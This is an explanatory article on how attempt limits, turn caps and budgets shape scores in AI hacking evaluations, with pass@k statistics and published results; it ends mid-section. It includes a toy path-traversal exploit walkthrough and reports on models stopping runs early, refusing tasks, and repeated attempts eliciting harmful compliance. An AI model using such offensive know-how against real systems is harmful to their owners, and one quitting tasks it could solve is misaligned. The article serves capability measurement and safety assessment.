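# How attempt counts, turn limits and inference compute change AI cyber evaluation scores

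## What is limited when an AI agent is tested on hacking tasks?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, reading files or sending requests to other machines. AI companies, government institutes and universities test agents on hacking tasks, normally in sealed-off environments, to find out how much a model could help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run such tests since February 2025 and uses them when it designs safeguards for a new model.

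The result of a hacking test is usually reported as a single number, the share of tasks the agent solved. That number depends on limits the testers set beforehand: how many times the agent may try each task, how many steps it may take per try, and how much text, time or money it may use. Testers need some limit, because an agent that has not solved a task could keep trying, and spending money, indefinitely. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. One run of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then closed to the public, cost $204 on average, so three runs at each flaw would cost about $25,000 for one model in one configuration. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), limits keep tests affordable and comparable,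 but they also build in the assumption that a larger budget would hardly change the result.

### One task from prompt to flag

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle whose answer is a hidden string called the flag. In an invented example, a restaurant's website lets visitors download menus, and the flag is in a file on the server, one folder above the menus. The agent receives a prompt with the server's address, a copy of the site's source code and the instruction to find the flag. The copy contains a dummy flag where the server has the real one.

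1. The model writes a command that lists the source files. The scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, runs the command and returns the output.
2. The model writes a command that prints the download code. The code takes whatever file name the visitor typed, deletes every "../" (the characters for "go up one folder") and looks for the rest in the menu folder.
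3. The model requests "../flag.txt". The server deletes the first three characters, finds no such menu and returns an error.
4. The model requests "....//flag.txt". The server deletes three characters from the middle, which leaves "../flag.txt", and returns the flag.
5. The model submits the string. A checking program compares it with the stored answer and accepts it.

Each numbered item is one turn: the model writes a message or command and receives the result. Papers also call this a step, a round or an iteration. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a collection of 40 tasks from professional-level CTF competitions, wrote the cycle as three operations:

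$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At turn $t$ the model reads the memory $m_t$ and produces a response $r_t$, which includes an action $a_t$. The scaffold carries out the action, which changes the environment from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields an observation $o_t$. The scaffold then updates the memory for the next turn. This memory is the model's only input, and the scaffold's designers choose what stays in it. The Cybench agent kept the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, so in the restaurant task the file listing from turn 1 would no longer be in memory by turn 5.

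With a cap of three turns, the same model would have scored zero on this task, even though the error at turn 3 was a step towards the answer. Real runs also include failed steps before a success. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to crash an image program with a malformed file. The agent searched the source code, installed a missing tool for inspecting binary files, and built a test file that did nothing. It then crashed the program by adding one null byte.

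### Two loops and where the limits act

A whole test of one task consists of two loops, one inside the other. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, set this out as an algorithm, which in simplified form reads:

```
repeat up to k times:                  (attempts)
    empty the memory, start afresh
    repeat up to N times:              (turns)
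        the model writes a command
        the scaffold runs it and returns the output
        if the task is solved: stop, success
```

One pass through the outer loop is an attempt, an independent run from a clean start. It is also called a run, trial, rollout, episode or epoch. By default, Wei and colleagues used 12 attempts of up to 20 turns each, or at most 240 turns per task. The algorithm stops at the first success, but testers who want to estimate a success rate may continue after it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) reports pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, based on 16 attempts at each CTF.

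The limit on attempts applies to the outer loop and the limit on turns to the inner one, but other limits can apply in more than one place. Zhang and colleagues capped tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at 2,000 per reply, while AISI allowed up to 50 million for a whole attempt. Time can also be limited at different levels. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, the limits are 900 seconds for one request to the model and four hours for the agent's whole run, with no cap on turns. A money limit is in effect a token limit whose size depends on the provider's prices. Testers can also combine limits, so that the run ends when the agent reaches any one of them. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), where agents have to find a flaw and then repair it, each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

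These units don't convert neatly into one another. Inspect Evals' re-implementation of *CyberGym* needed a limit of 202 messages to match the original's 100 turns, because its software counts messages (presumably two per turn, plus two to open the conversation). Time is even harder to convert. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent two hours per task, and the average number of calls to the model ranged from 54 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. Lee and Brumley cite this eightfold spread as a reason to limit turns instead of time. Their argument is sound, but the spread overstates the difference in speed, because Opus 4.7 stopped by itself after 14 minutes on average. The seven models still ranged from roughly 2 to 5.4 calls per minute, so the same time limit allows some models many more calls than others.

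A turn cap does not limit how much a model thinks in each turn. Many recent models write out reasoning before they give a message or a command, and these thinking tokens add to the tokens in the command, the prompt and the returned output. A turn with a page of reasoning counts the same as a turn with none. When Wang and colleagues compared models with and without thinking on CyberGym, they held both to 100 turns but allowed more output tokens for thinking, so the two arms had the same turn limit but different token limits. A cap on reply length can severely limit thinking. Zhang and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, often returned an empty response under their 2,000-token cap, and they raised the cap to 32,768 tokens for that model alone. The reasoning had probably used up the allowance before any command appeared.

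A submission is an answer that the agent sends for checking, and one attempt may allow one submission or any number. In Cybench, the first submission ends the attempt. If the model in the restaurant task had submitted the dummy flag from the source code, it would have failed immediately, with most of its turns unused. In ExploitBench, the agent may call the grader as often as it likes and keeps credit for anything it has demonstrated. To prevent guessing, Lee and Brumley return only a list of passes and fails and change the secret values at every call. CyberGym provides more feedback, since the agent sees the exit code and the program's output after each submission and can use them to revise its input.

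The word "attempt" can mean a full run or a single input tried within one, which can hide how many guesses an agent gets. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), which uses ten CyberGym tasks, calls the inputs an agent tries within a single run "candidate attempts" and lets the agent choose its final submission. A score for "one attempt" can therefore include a series of checked guesses on CyberGym but only one guess on Cybench.

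### Four kinds of task

In a CTF, the agent must find a weakness in a program or server built as a puzzle and exploit it to recover the flag. Difficulty varies widely. In Cybench, the fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest.

In a vulnerability reproduction task, the agent gets the source code of real software and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In CyberGym, which has 1,507 of these tasks, the input must crash the unpatched version of the software but not the patched one.

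An exploit development task gives the agent a known flaw and requires a working attack, typically one that runs the attacker's own code on the target. This is much harder than reproducing the flaw, because a crash shows that an attacker can reach the bug but not that they can do harm with it (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to plan and carry out an attack of many linked steps. One OpenAI range imitates an online shop. The agent starts on one Linux machine and has to find administrator credentials on a second server, use them to break into the web server, and from there steal data from cloud storage.

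The same limit affects each kind of task differently. Lee and Brumley report that, on the V8 flaws Mythos Preview fully exploited, it had its first building blocks within about 40 turns and reached code execution between turns 110 and 200. Under CyberGym's 100-turn cap, which is ample for many reproduction tasks, those successes would have counted as failures. Testers also disagree on whether longer tasks should get more attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports up to 30 attempts on CTFs but only 5 on cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines, whereas OpenAI ran each CTF 16 times and its shop scenario 30 times in each configuration.

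### The spread of limits

The table lists the limits behind some widely cited scores. The $2 in the fourth row is the cost limit on CyberGym's public leaderboard, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), which adds that real attackers rarely face a similar limit.

| Test | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (2024, history) | 15 turns and one submission per attempt; 1 attempt in the main comparison of models, 3 in the comparison of scaffolds | Zhang and colleagues |
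| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card (February 2025) | 30 attempts on CTFs, 5 on cyber ranges | Anthropic |
| o3 and o4-mini system card (April 2025) | 16 attempts per CTF, scored as pass@12 | OpenAI |
| CyberGym leaderboard (as of October 2025) | $2 of model queries per task | Anthropic |
| AISI's long runs (models up to November 2025) | 50 million tokens per attempt | AISI |
| ExploitBench (May 2026) | 300 turns per attempt, 3 attempts, unlimited submissions | Lee and Brumley |
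| ExploitGym (May 2026) | 2 hours, 1 attempt | Wang and colleagues |
| CyberGym-E2E (June 2026) | $10 and 90 minutes per run | *CyberGym-E2E* |

Two rows that share a unit can still have very different limits. Cybench allowed at most 45 turns on a task, across three attempts, while ExploitBench allows 900.

A failed attempt counts as zero whatever the reason for it. In ExploitGym, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, ran out of time on 36% and 24% of tasks respectively. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited, and that GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Some of the flaws may in fact be unexploitable, in which case no budget would have helped.

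An AI agent may end a run with budget left over before it has reached the limit of its ability. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models in their test stalled at many different points and did not cluster at turn 300, which they take as a sign that the turn cap was not the main obstacle. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran two other models on the same 41 flaws with a ceiling of 2,000 turns, and the models ended 96.7% and 92.7% of the runs themselves by replying without a further command. In separate runs with the same ceiling, the scaffold answered every such reply with a request to carry on, and condensed the history when it grew too long. The average number of capabilities demonstrated, out of 16, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for one model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for the other. The lower scores had therefore measured how readily the models stopped as well as their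 skill.

AISI wants testers to publish their caps on turns, tokens, cost and time alongside their scores. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a model that scored zero was unable to do the task or reached a limit first.

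## How is success over several attempts calculated?

Two attempts by the same agent at the same task can end differently because a language model draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software issues and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, but setting it to zero did not make the runs repeatable. An agent therefore has some probability $p$ of solving a given task in one attempt, which a test can only estimate.

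The value of $p$ depends on the limits as well as the agent. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) writes the measure as PASS@(k,T), where T is the turn limit, but the usual notation omits the turn limit.

pass@1 is $p$ averaged over the tasks in the test. For pass@k, suppose that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another. All $k$ attempts at a task then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

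$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over the tasks.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

Testers don't know $p$. They know that the agent succeeded $c$ times in $n$ attempts. The simplest way to get pass@k is to make exactly $k$ attempts and see whether any succeeded, but this gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made more attempts than they needed (200 per programming problem, for values of $k$ up to 100). They then calculated how often a random selection of $k$ of those attempts would contain a success. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The estimate for one task is therefore

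$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If $k$ is larger than the number of failures, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1.

If an agent solved a task in 2 of 12 attempts, its estimated pass@1 is 2/12, or 0.17. Of the 792 possible sets of 5 attempts, 252 contain only failures, so its estimated pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or 0.68.

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. Any five attempts chosen before the test starts will all fail with probability $(1-p)^5$. There are 792 such groups of five, and the estimator uses the share of them that contain only failures. The expected share is also $(1-p)^5$, even though the groups overlap, because each group has the same chance of containing only failures. Chen and colleagues reach the same result algebraically, by weighting the estimate for each possible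 number of successes by the probability of that number.

The "plug-in" estimate of pass@k is a shortcut that substitutes the observed success rate, $c/n$, for $p$ in the formula, giving $1-(1-c/n)^k$. For 2 successes in 12 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − (10/12)^5 = 0.60. This is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the 12 with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once. Without replacement, the chance of drawing another failure falls from 10 in 12 to 9 in 11 to 8 in 10, and so on.

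The plug-in formula underestimates pass@5 on average, although it gives the right answer when the observed success rate equals the true one. An agent with $p$ exactly 2/12 has a true pass@5 of 0.60, but it gets exactly 2 successes in only about 30% of 12-attempt tests. In 11% of them it gets none, and both formulas return zero. Averaged over all possible counts, the unbiased estimator gives 0.60 and the plug-in gives 0.53. The plug-in is low because $(1-x)^k$ is convex, so an unlucky count lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky count raises it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. They also point out that a plug-in score can rise just because the testers made more attempts, so two laboratories testing identical agents could publish different values of pass@k.

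### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Evaluators must apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving every task in a test. Its pass@1 is 0.20 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89. Another agent always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.20, because retries add nothing. Applying the formula to the overall 20% would give a pass@10 of 0.89 for both agents. Pooling tasks like this overstates pass@k whenever they differ in difficulty, whereas the plug-in error within a task understates it.

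Real agents fall between these two cases. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have reached 88% in five attempts, but its measured pass@5 was 52.9%. Chen and colleagues' model had chances of 90%, 17% and 0.5% of solving three of their programming problems in a single attempt. Given a hundred attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve the first two, but would have about a 60% chance of never solving the third.

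A change that improves pass@1 may therefore do little for pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on about 500 simulated office tasks. Fine-tuning raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the business scenario. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The best settings for pass@1 and pass@k may also differ. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts are more useful when only one has to succeed. A cyber evaluation that tunes its settings on single attempts may therefore underestimate what the same model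 can achieve over many.

### The scaling law for repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and coding tasks and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. This is pass@k under another name. For most models and tasks, the curve roughly followed an exponentiated power law:

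$$\text{pass@}k\approx\exp(ak^{b})$$

The signs matter here. Since pass@k is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so $a$ has to be negative. As pass@k rises towards 1 the logarithm shrinks towards zero, so $b$ has to be negative as well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the same law with two positive constants, which is easier to read:

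$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)\approx ak^{-b},\qquad a,b>0$$

Brown and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to fix real software issues. Each attempt was a complete run of many turns. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Fitting the second form of the law to these two results gives $a=1.84$ and $b=0.21$. With those values, the law predicts 27% for five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. If every issue had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 58%.

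Wei and colleagues make a sign error when they quote this law in their study of hacking agents. They write it as $\exp(ak^{-b})$ and say that $a$ and $b are typically both negative. A negative $b$ makes the exponent $-b$ positive, so predicted success falls with more attempts. With the constants above, it would drop from 15.9% at one attempt to 0.3% at 250. Either $b$ should be positive or the minus sign in front of it should be removed. Their measured curves rise as expected, so the error affects only readers who copy the formula.

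The power law seems odd because, for any single task, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential decline for individual problems, using mathematics problems and attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. They traced the power law to the variation in $p$ across tasks.

The easiest case to work out is a test whose tasks have values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that a task is still unsolved after $k$ attempts is

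$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

So 50% of tasks remain unsolved after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every task had a 50% chance instead, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine. With the even spread, the easy tasks are solved early, and those left after $k$ attempts mostly have $p$ around $1/k$ or lower. Another tenfold increase in attempts solves most of the tasks with $p$ around $1/k$, but few of those with a far lower $p$.

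Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of tasks near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The even spread is the case $b=1$. A smaller $b$ means more tasks are close to zero, so success improves more slowly with extra attempts. Without enough tasks near zero, there is no power law. For example, Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the available number of attempts, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

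The power law can also overestimate success, because it always climbs to 100% eventually, even if some tasks are impossible for the agent. Brown and colleagues tested the Pythia family of models on competitive programming, and every model scored zero after 10,000 samples per problem. Hacking tests may well contain impossible tasks too, and a fitted power law would predict that the agent eventually solves them.

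### When every attempt has to succeed

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for the opposite situation. They define pass^k ("pass hat k") as the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task it is $p^k$, and the same counting argument gives the unbiased estimator:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

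With 2 successes in 12 attempts, only one of the 66 possible pairs of attempts consists of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.015. The plug-in estimate, (2/12)² = 0.028, is too high, again because of curvature.

In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Like pass@k, pass^k depends heavily on how much difficulty varies between tasks. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of about 2%.

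The table applies all three measures to the two invented agents from earlier.

| Measure | Question it answers | 20% chance on every task | Always solves a fifth, never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does one attempt succeed? | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| pass@10 | How often do ten attempts include a success? | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| pass^10 | How often do all ten attempts succeed? | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |

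Pass@k is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry freely and needs to get in only once, while a company that relies on an agent to repair its software every night would care more about pass^k.

pass@k also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of $k$ samples when an oracle does the picking. On mathematics problems with no automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. When they had to settle on one answer, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In a CTF the flag removes this difficulty.

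### What breaks the formula

The estimator treats the $n$ attempts as interchangeable, so that any $k$ of them could have been the first $k$. This assumption fails if an agent carries notes from one attempt to the next. If an agent fails six times, works out what was wrong, and then succeeds six times, the formula gives a pass@3 of 0.91 ($n=12$, $c=6$), although the agent's first three attempts all failed. Wei and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own prompt after each failure, so they dropped the estimator and reported the share of tasks solved within the first $k$ rounds, which is valid whether or not the attempts are independent.

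Remembering a failed attempt may not help, either. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compared a bug-fixing agent's retries with and without a record of the failed attempt. Retries without the record succeeded 29.8% of the time, and the plausible effect of adding it ranged from a small harm to a gain of about 19 percentage points.

Counting steps within an attempt as separate attempts also violates the independence assumption. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises work that sets $n$ to the number of test cases run on one program. The same mistake is easy to make in hacking tests that allow many submissions per attempt.

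If testers stop each task at the first success, $c/n$ overestimates pass@1. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt. A task solved on the first attempt counts as 100%, one solved on the second as 50%, and so on. The average is 40%, twice the true rate. Testers who stop early can still report how many tasks the agent solved within $k$ attempts.

Reporting only the best of several runs also distorts scores. The agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% scored 37.0% in the best of its ten runs over the whole benchmark. That figure overstates pass@1 because it includes luck, and it is far below pass@10, which takes the best attempt on each task separately. Across the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the highest and lowest runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, enough to produce an apparent improvement where there is none.

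Scores are also inflated when testers try several prompts or scaffolds and publish the best result. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), three scaffold versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 in the runs that got them selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 in fresh runs. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias from such selection across 11 models. Testers can address this by running the chosen version again and reporting the new score. An attacker may also try many scaffolds, so a test can legitimately include that search, but the search should then count toward the test's budget.

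The estimator also becomes noisy when $k$ is close to $n$. At $k=n$, a task scores 1 if the agent ever succeeded and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's use of 16 attempts for pass@12 is only slightly better, since a task scores 0 with no successes, 0.75 with one and 0.95 with two. The estimate is still unbiased, and averaging over tasks reduces the noise, but not by much on a small test. With 40 tasks and $k=n$, the 95% margin of error can be as large as 15 points either way. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least two to four times as many attempts as $k$, which for pass@12 would mean 24 to 48.

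More attempts at each task do not make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. When the average success rate was used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, its standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, which made the test look about three times as precise as it was.

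The formula is undefined when $k$ is larger than $n$, and the counts alone don't determine the success rate over $k$ attempts. Sixteen attempts can hardly distinguish a task with a 1-in-500 chance of success from one with a 1-in-50,000 chance, yet 1,000 attempts would probably solve the first and not the second. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) calculated the size of this uncertainty using Brown and colleagues' data for a Llama model on mathematics problems. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, the results of 16 attempts at each would be consistent with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The figure from the full data was 3.1%.

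Forecasts beyond $n$ attempts therefore require assuming how difficulty is distributed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and make extra attempts on the harder problems. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a mixture of beta distributions. From five attempts per task, they predicted success measures for up to 60 attempts with average errors of 1.4 to 6.6 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 15 for the plug-in. They recommend the ordinary estimator when $n$ is at least $k$, and the fitted curve only when $k$ is larger than $n$.

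The fitted curve can still be badly wrong when successes are rare. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the counts expected from 64 attempts per problem on a set of school mathematics problems. The fit predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the estimate based on 10,000 attempts per problem was about 0.2%. Almost all of that 0.2% came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts.

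## How much do extra attempts add?

In published hacking tests, the gain in an agent's success rate from extra attempts has ranged from zero to more than 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to thirty attempts

In October 2025 Anthropic published results for its models on Cybench with one, ten and thirty attempts per task. It left out three of the 40 tasks because they were difficult to set up. Within ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February of that year. Sonnet 4.5 solved more tasks with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, solved with ten.

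On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws with one attempt and a $2 spending cap. With 30 attempts and no cap, it reproduced 66.7%. Anthropic removed the cap and added the attempts at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the 38-point rise came from retrying. But 30 attempts at a task cost about $45, an average of $1.50 each, so the $2 cap would have stopped only the more expensive runs. I think retries therefore account for most of the rise.

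However, the expensive runs may have been on harder tasks, where a longer run would help most. A score for 30 attempts under the $2 cap would settle the question.

CyberGym also counts previously unreported flaws. Sonnet 4.5 found such flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with thirty. This was more than a sixfold increase, compared with 2.3-fold for known flaws. When single attempts rarely succeed, a test with one attempt per task misses most of what the model can find. Successes were even rarer for Claude Opus 4.6, which turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). A test with five attempts would very probably have recorded no successes.

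The same system card reports single-attempt CyberGym scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 therefore scored about as high in one attempt as Sonnet 4.5 did in thirty, although the spending limits may have differed.

### Retries and longer runs on three sets of CTFs

Wei and colleagues separately raised the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the turn cap from 10 to 30. They also removed a tool that let their agent give up. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model with publicly downloadable weights. They tested it on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, which draws on a competition for high-school students, on 200 tasks from New York University's annual competition, and on Cybench.

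Extra attempts helped, but with diminishing returns. On InterCode, with 20 turns per attempt, the agent left an average of 15.1 of the 36 tasks unsolved after one attempt, 11.5 after two, 8.9 after five and 7.0 after ten. The second attempt added an average of 3.6 solved tasks, while the tenth added only 0.3.

Tripling the turn cap helped less than adding attempts. With one attempt per task, the average number of failures fell from 18.7 to 15.1 on InterCode, from 194.9 to 193.2 on the New York tasks and from 38.0 to 37.5 on Cybench. In a separate InterCode test with caps of up to 80 turns, success stopped rising at 40 turns.

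The failure records help explain this, because most of the runs that no longer hit the turn cap failed for another reason. On the New York tasks, the higher cap cut the number of runs that ran out of turns from 131 to 73. But failures from badly formatted output rose from 14 to about 60, and runs that overflowed the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) rose from 13 to about 32.

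Some agents also got stuck in loops. In one run capped at 60 turns, an agent attacking a stock-trading program repeated the same message from turn 5 until it reached the cap. More turns would not have helped, but a new attempt with an empty memory might have.

Wei and colleagues then calculated what an attacker could gain from 8 hours on an H100 AI processor, at a cost of less than $36. They report an improvement of more than 40% on InterCode. This gain is relative to a pass@1 of 0.58, so the share of tasks solved rises from 58% to more than 81%, or by about 23 percentage points. Ten ordinary retries had already brought the agent to almost 81%.

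### Rewriting the prompt after each failure

The most effective use of the 8 hours was to let the model revise its own prompt. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of that attempt, the reason it had ended and any earlier advice. It then wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the scaffold added this advice to the prompt for the next attempt. The model solved more tasks this way than with independent retries, even though the budget covered at most 15 rounds of rewriting, compared with 33 retries.

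Independent retries all start from the same prompt, so if the model tends to choose a hopeless approach to a task, most retries will repeat the mistake. Advising the model against that approach can improve the next attempt's chances by leading it to try a different one.

For the same number of attempts, though, the measured advantage of rewriting was small. After five attempts, 8.0 tasks remained unsolved with rewriting and 8.9 without it. After ten, the figures were 6.7 and 7.0. (Wei and colleagues' text gives 7.29 for ten retries, but their table shows this is the figure for nine.) Results with and without rewriting differed by 1.1 tasks on the first attempt, before any advice existed, so chance alone could produce the 0.3-task gap after ten.

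The reasons for the advantage are also uncertain. Wei and colleagues point out that rewriting reduced formatting failures from 2.9 tasks to 0.2, but independent retries reduced them almost as much, from 2.4 to 0.1. In their example of a successful rewrite, the agent had to decrypt a short text, and the advice was to stop brute-force guessing and build keys from common cryptographic terms. The agent solved the task by shifting every letter by the same amount and then correcting the capitals, neither of which the advice had suggested.

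Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k understates the threat from an attacker who adapts. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. Pass@k treats attempts as independent, as if the attacker learned nothing from failure. A real attacker can read the logs and change the prompt or the tools, at least when the target can be reset between attempts. A measured pass@k is therefore not an upper limit on what that attacker could achieve in $k$ attempts.

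Kang and colleagues found a much larger effect from changing how the agent works within each attempt. They gave MiMo-V2.6-Pro three runs at each of the 21 V8 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, and counted every capability MiMo showed in at least one run. It scored 32.4% of the maximum when it could end its own runs, and 53.3% with the requests to carry on described earlier. It scored 67.0% when the scaffold also made a summary whenever the model kept trying to stop, and told it to record claims that something was impossible as unproven. All three setups had the same number of attempts and the same 2,000-turn limit.

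### When retries add little

An agent's average score on one attempt limits how much extra attempts can add. If one attempt solves 2% of tasks on average, two attempts can't solve more than 4%, however varied they are. An agent that already solves 98% can gain at most 2 percentage points.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how small the gain from extra attempts can be. It tested small open-weight Qwen3 models with up to five attempts per CTF, before and after training them on simulated solutions derived from competitors' write-ups. On 192 of the New York tasks, a second attempt raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 2.0% to 3.0%, or about two more tasks. The trained version rose from 7.7% to 9.6%, and the trained models' gains were levelling off by the fifth attempt.

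Zhuo and colleagues suggest that retries help only when a model's attempts are varied and based on sound reasoning. But the second attempt raised the untrained model's score by 50% relative to its starting point, compared with 25% for the trained model. The untrained model's absolute gain may be small simply because it could solve so few tasks.

Training can also make retries less useful. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 of its own successful runs. After ten passes through this data, the model did better with one attempt on the tasks used for training but worse with many, because its attempts had become less varied.

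Extra attempts cannot raise a score that is already 100%, and some models now reach that score on Cybench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench tasks for its April 2026 system card. Pass@1 was 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten attempts, so its pass@10 was also 100%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its strongest models. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists five cyber evaluations, which do not include Cybench.

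Harder tests have also become saturated. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, counting three runs with prompts to continue and three without. Later that year, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's ExploitBench score as 100%. noze's article on OpenAI's figures, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 39.0% for the same model on a version of the benchmark dated June to August 2026, so retries could again raise scores on that version.

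### Results on harder tests in 2026

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 received a program that triggered each flaw and had to turn it into a precise form of control, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address. Over five complete runs, it solved an average of 40.8% of the 25 Linux tasks and 24.0% of the 20 Windows tasks. It solved 21 Linux tasks (84%) at least once, but only 7 Windows tasks (35%). The two sets used different tools, prompts and call limits, so the operating system may not be the reason for the difference.

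SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. According to DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, experts wrote its 19 programs for the benchmark and kept them private so that models could not recognise them from training. noze gives OpenAI's results for one attempt and for four.

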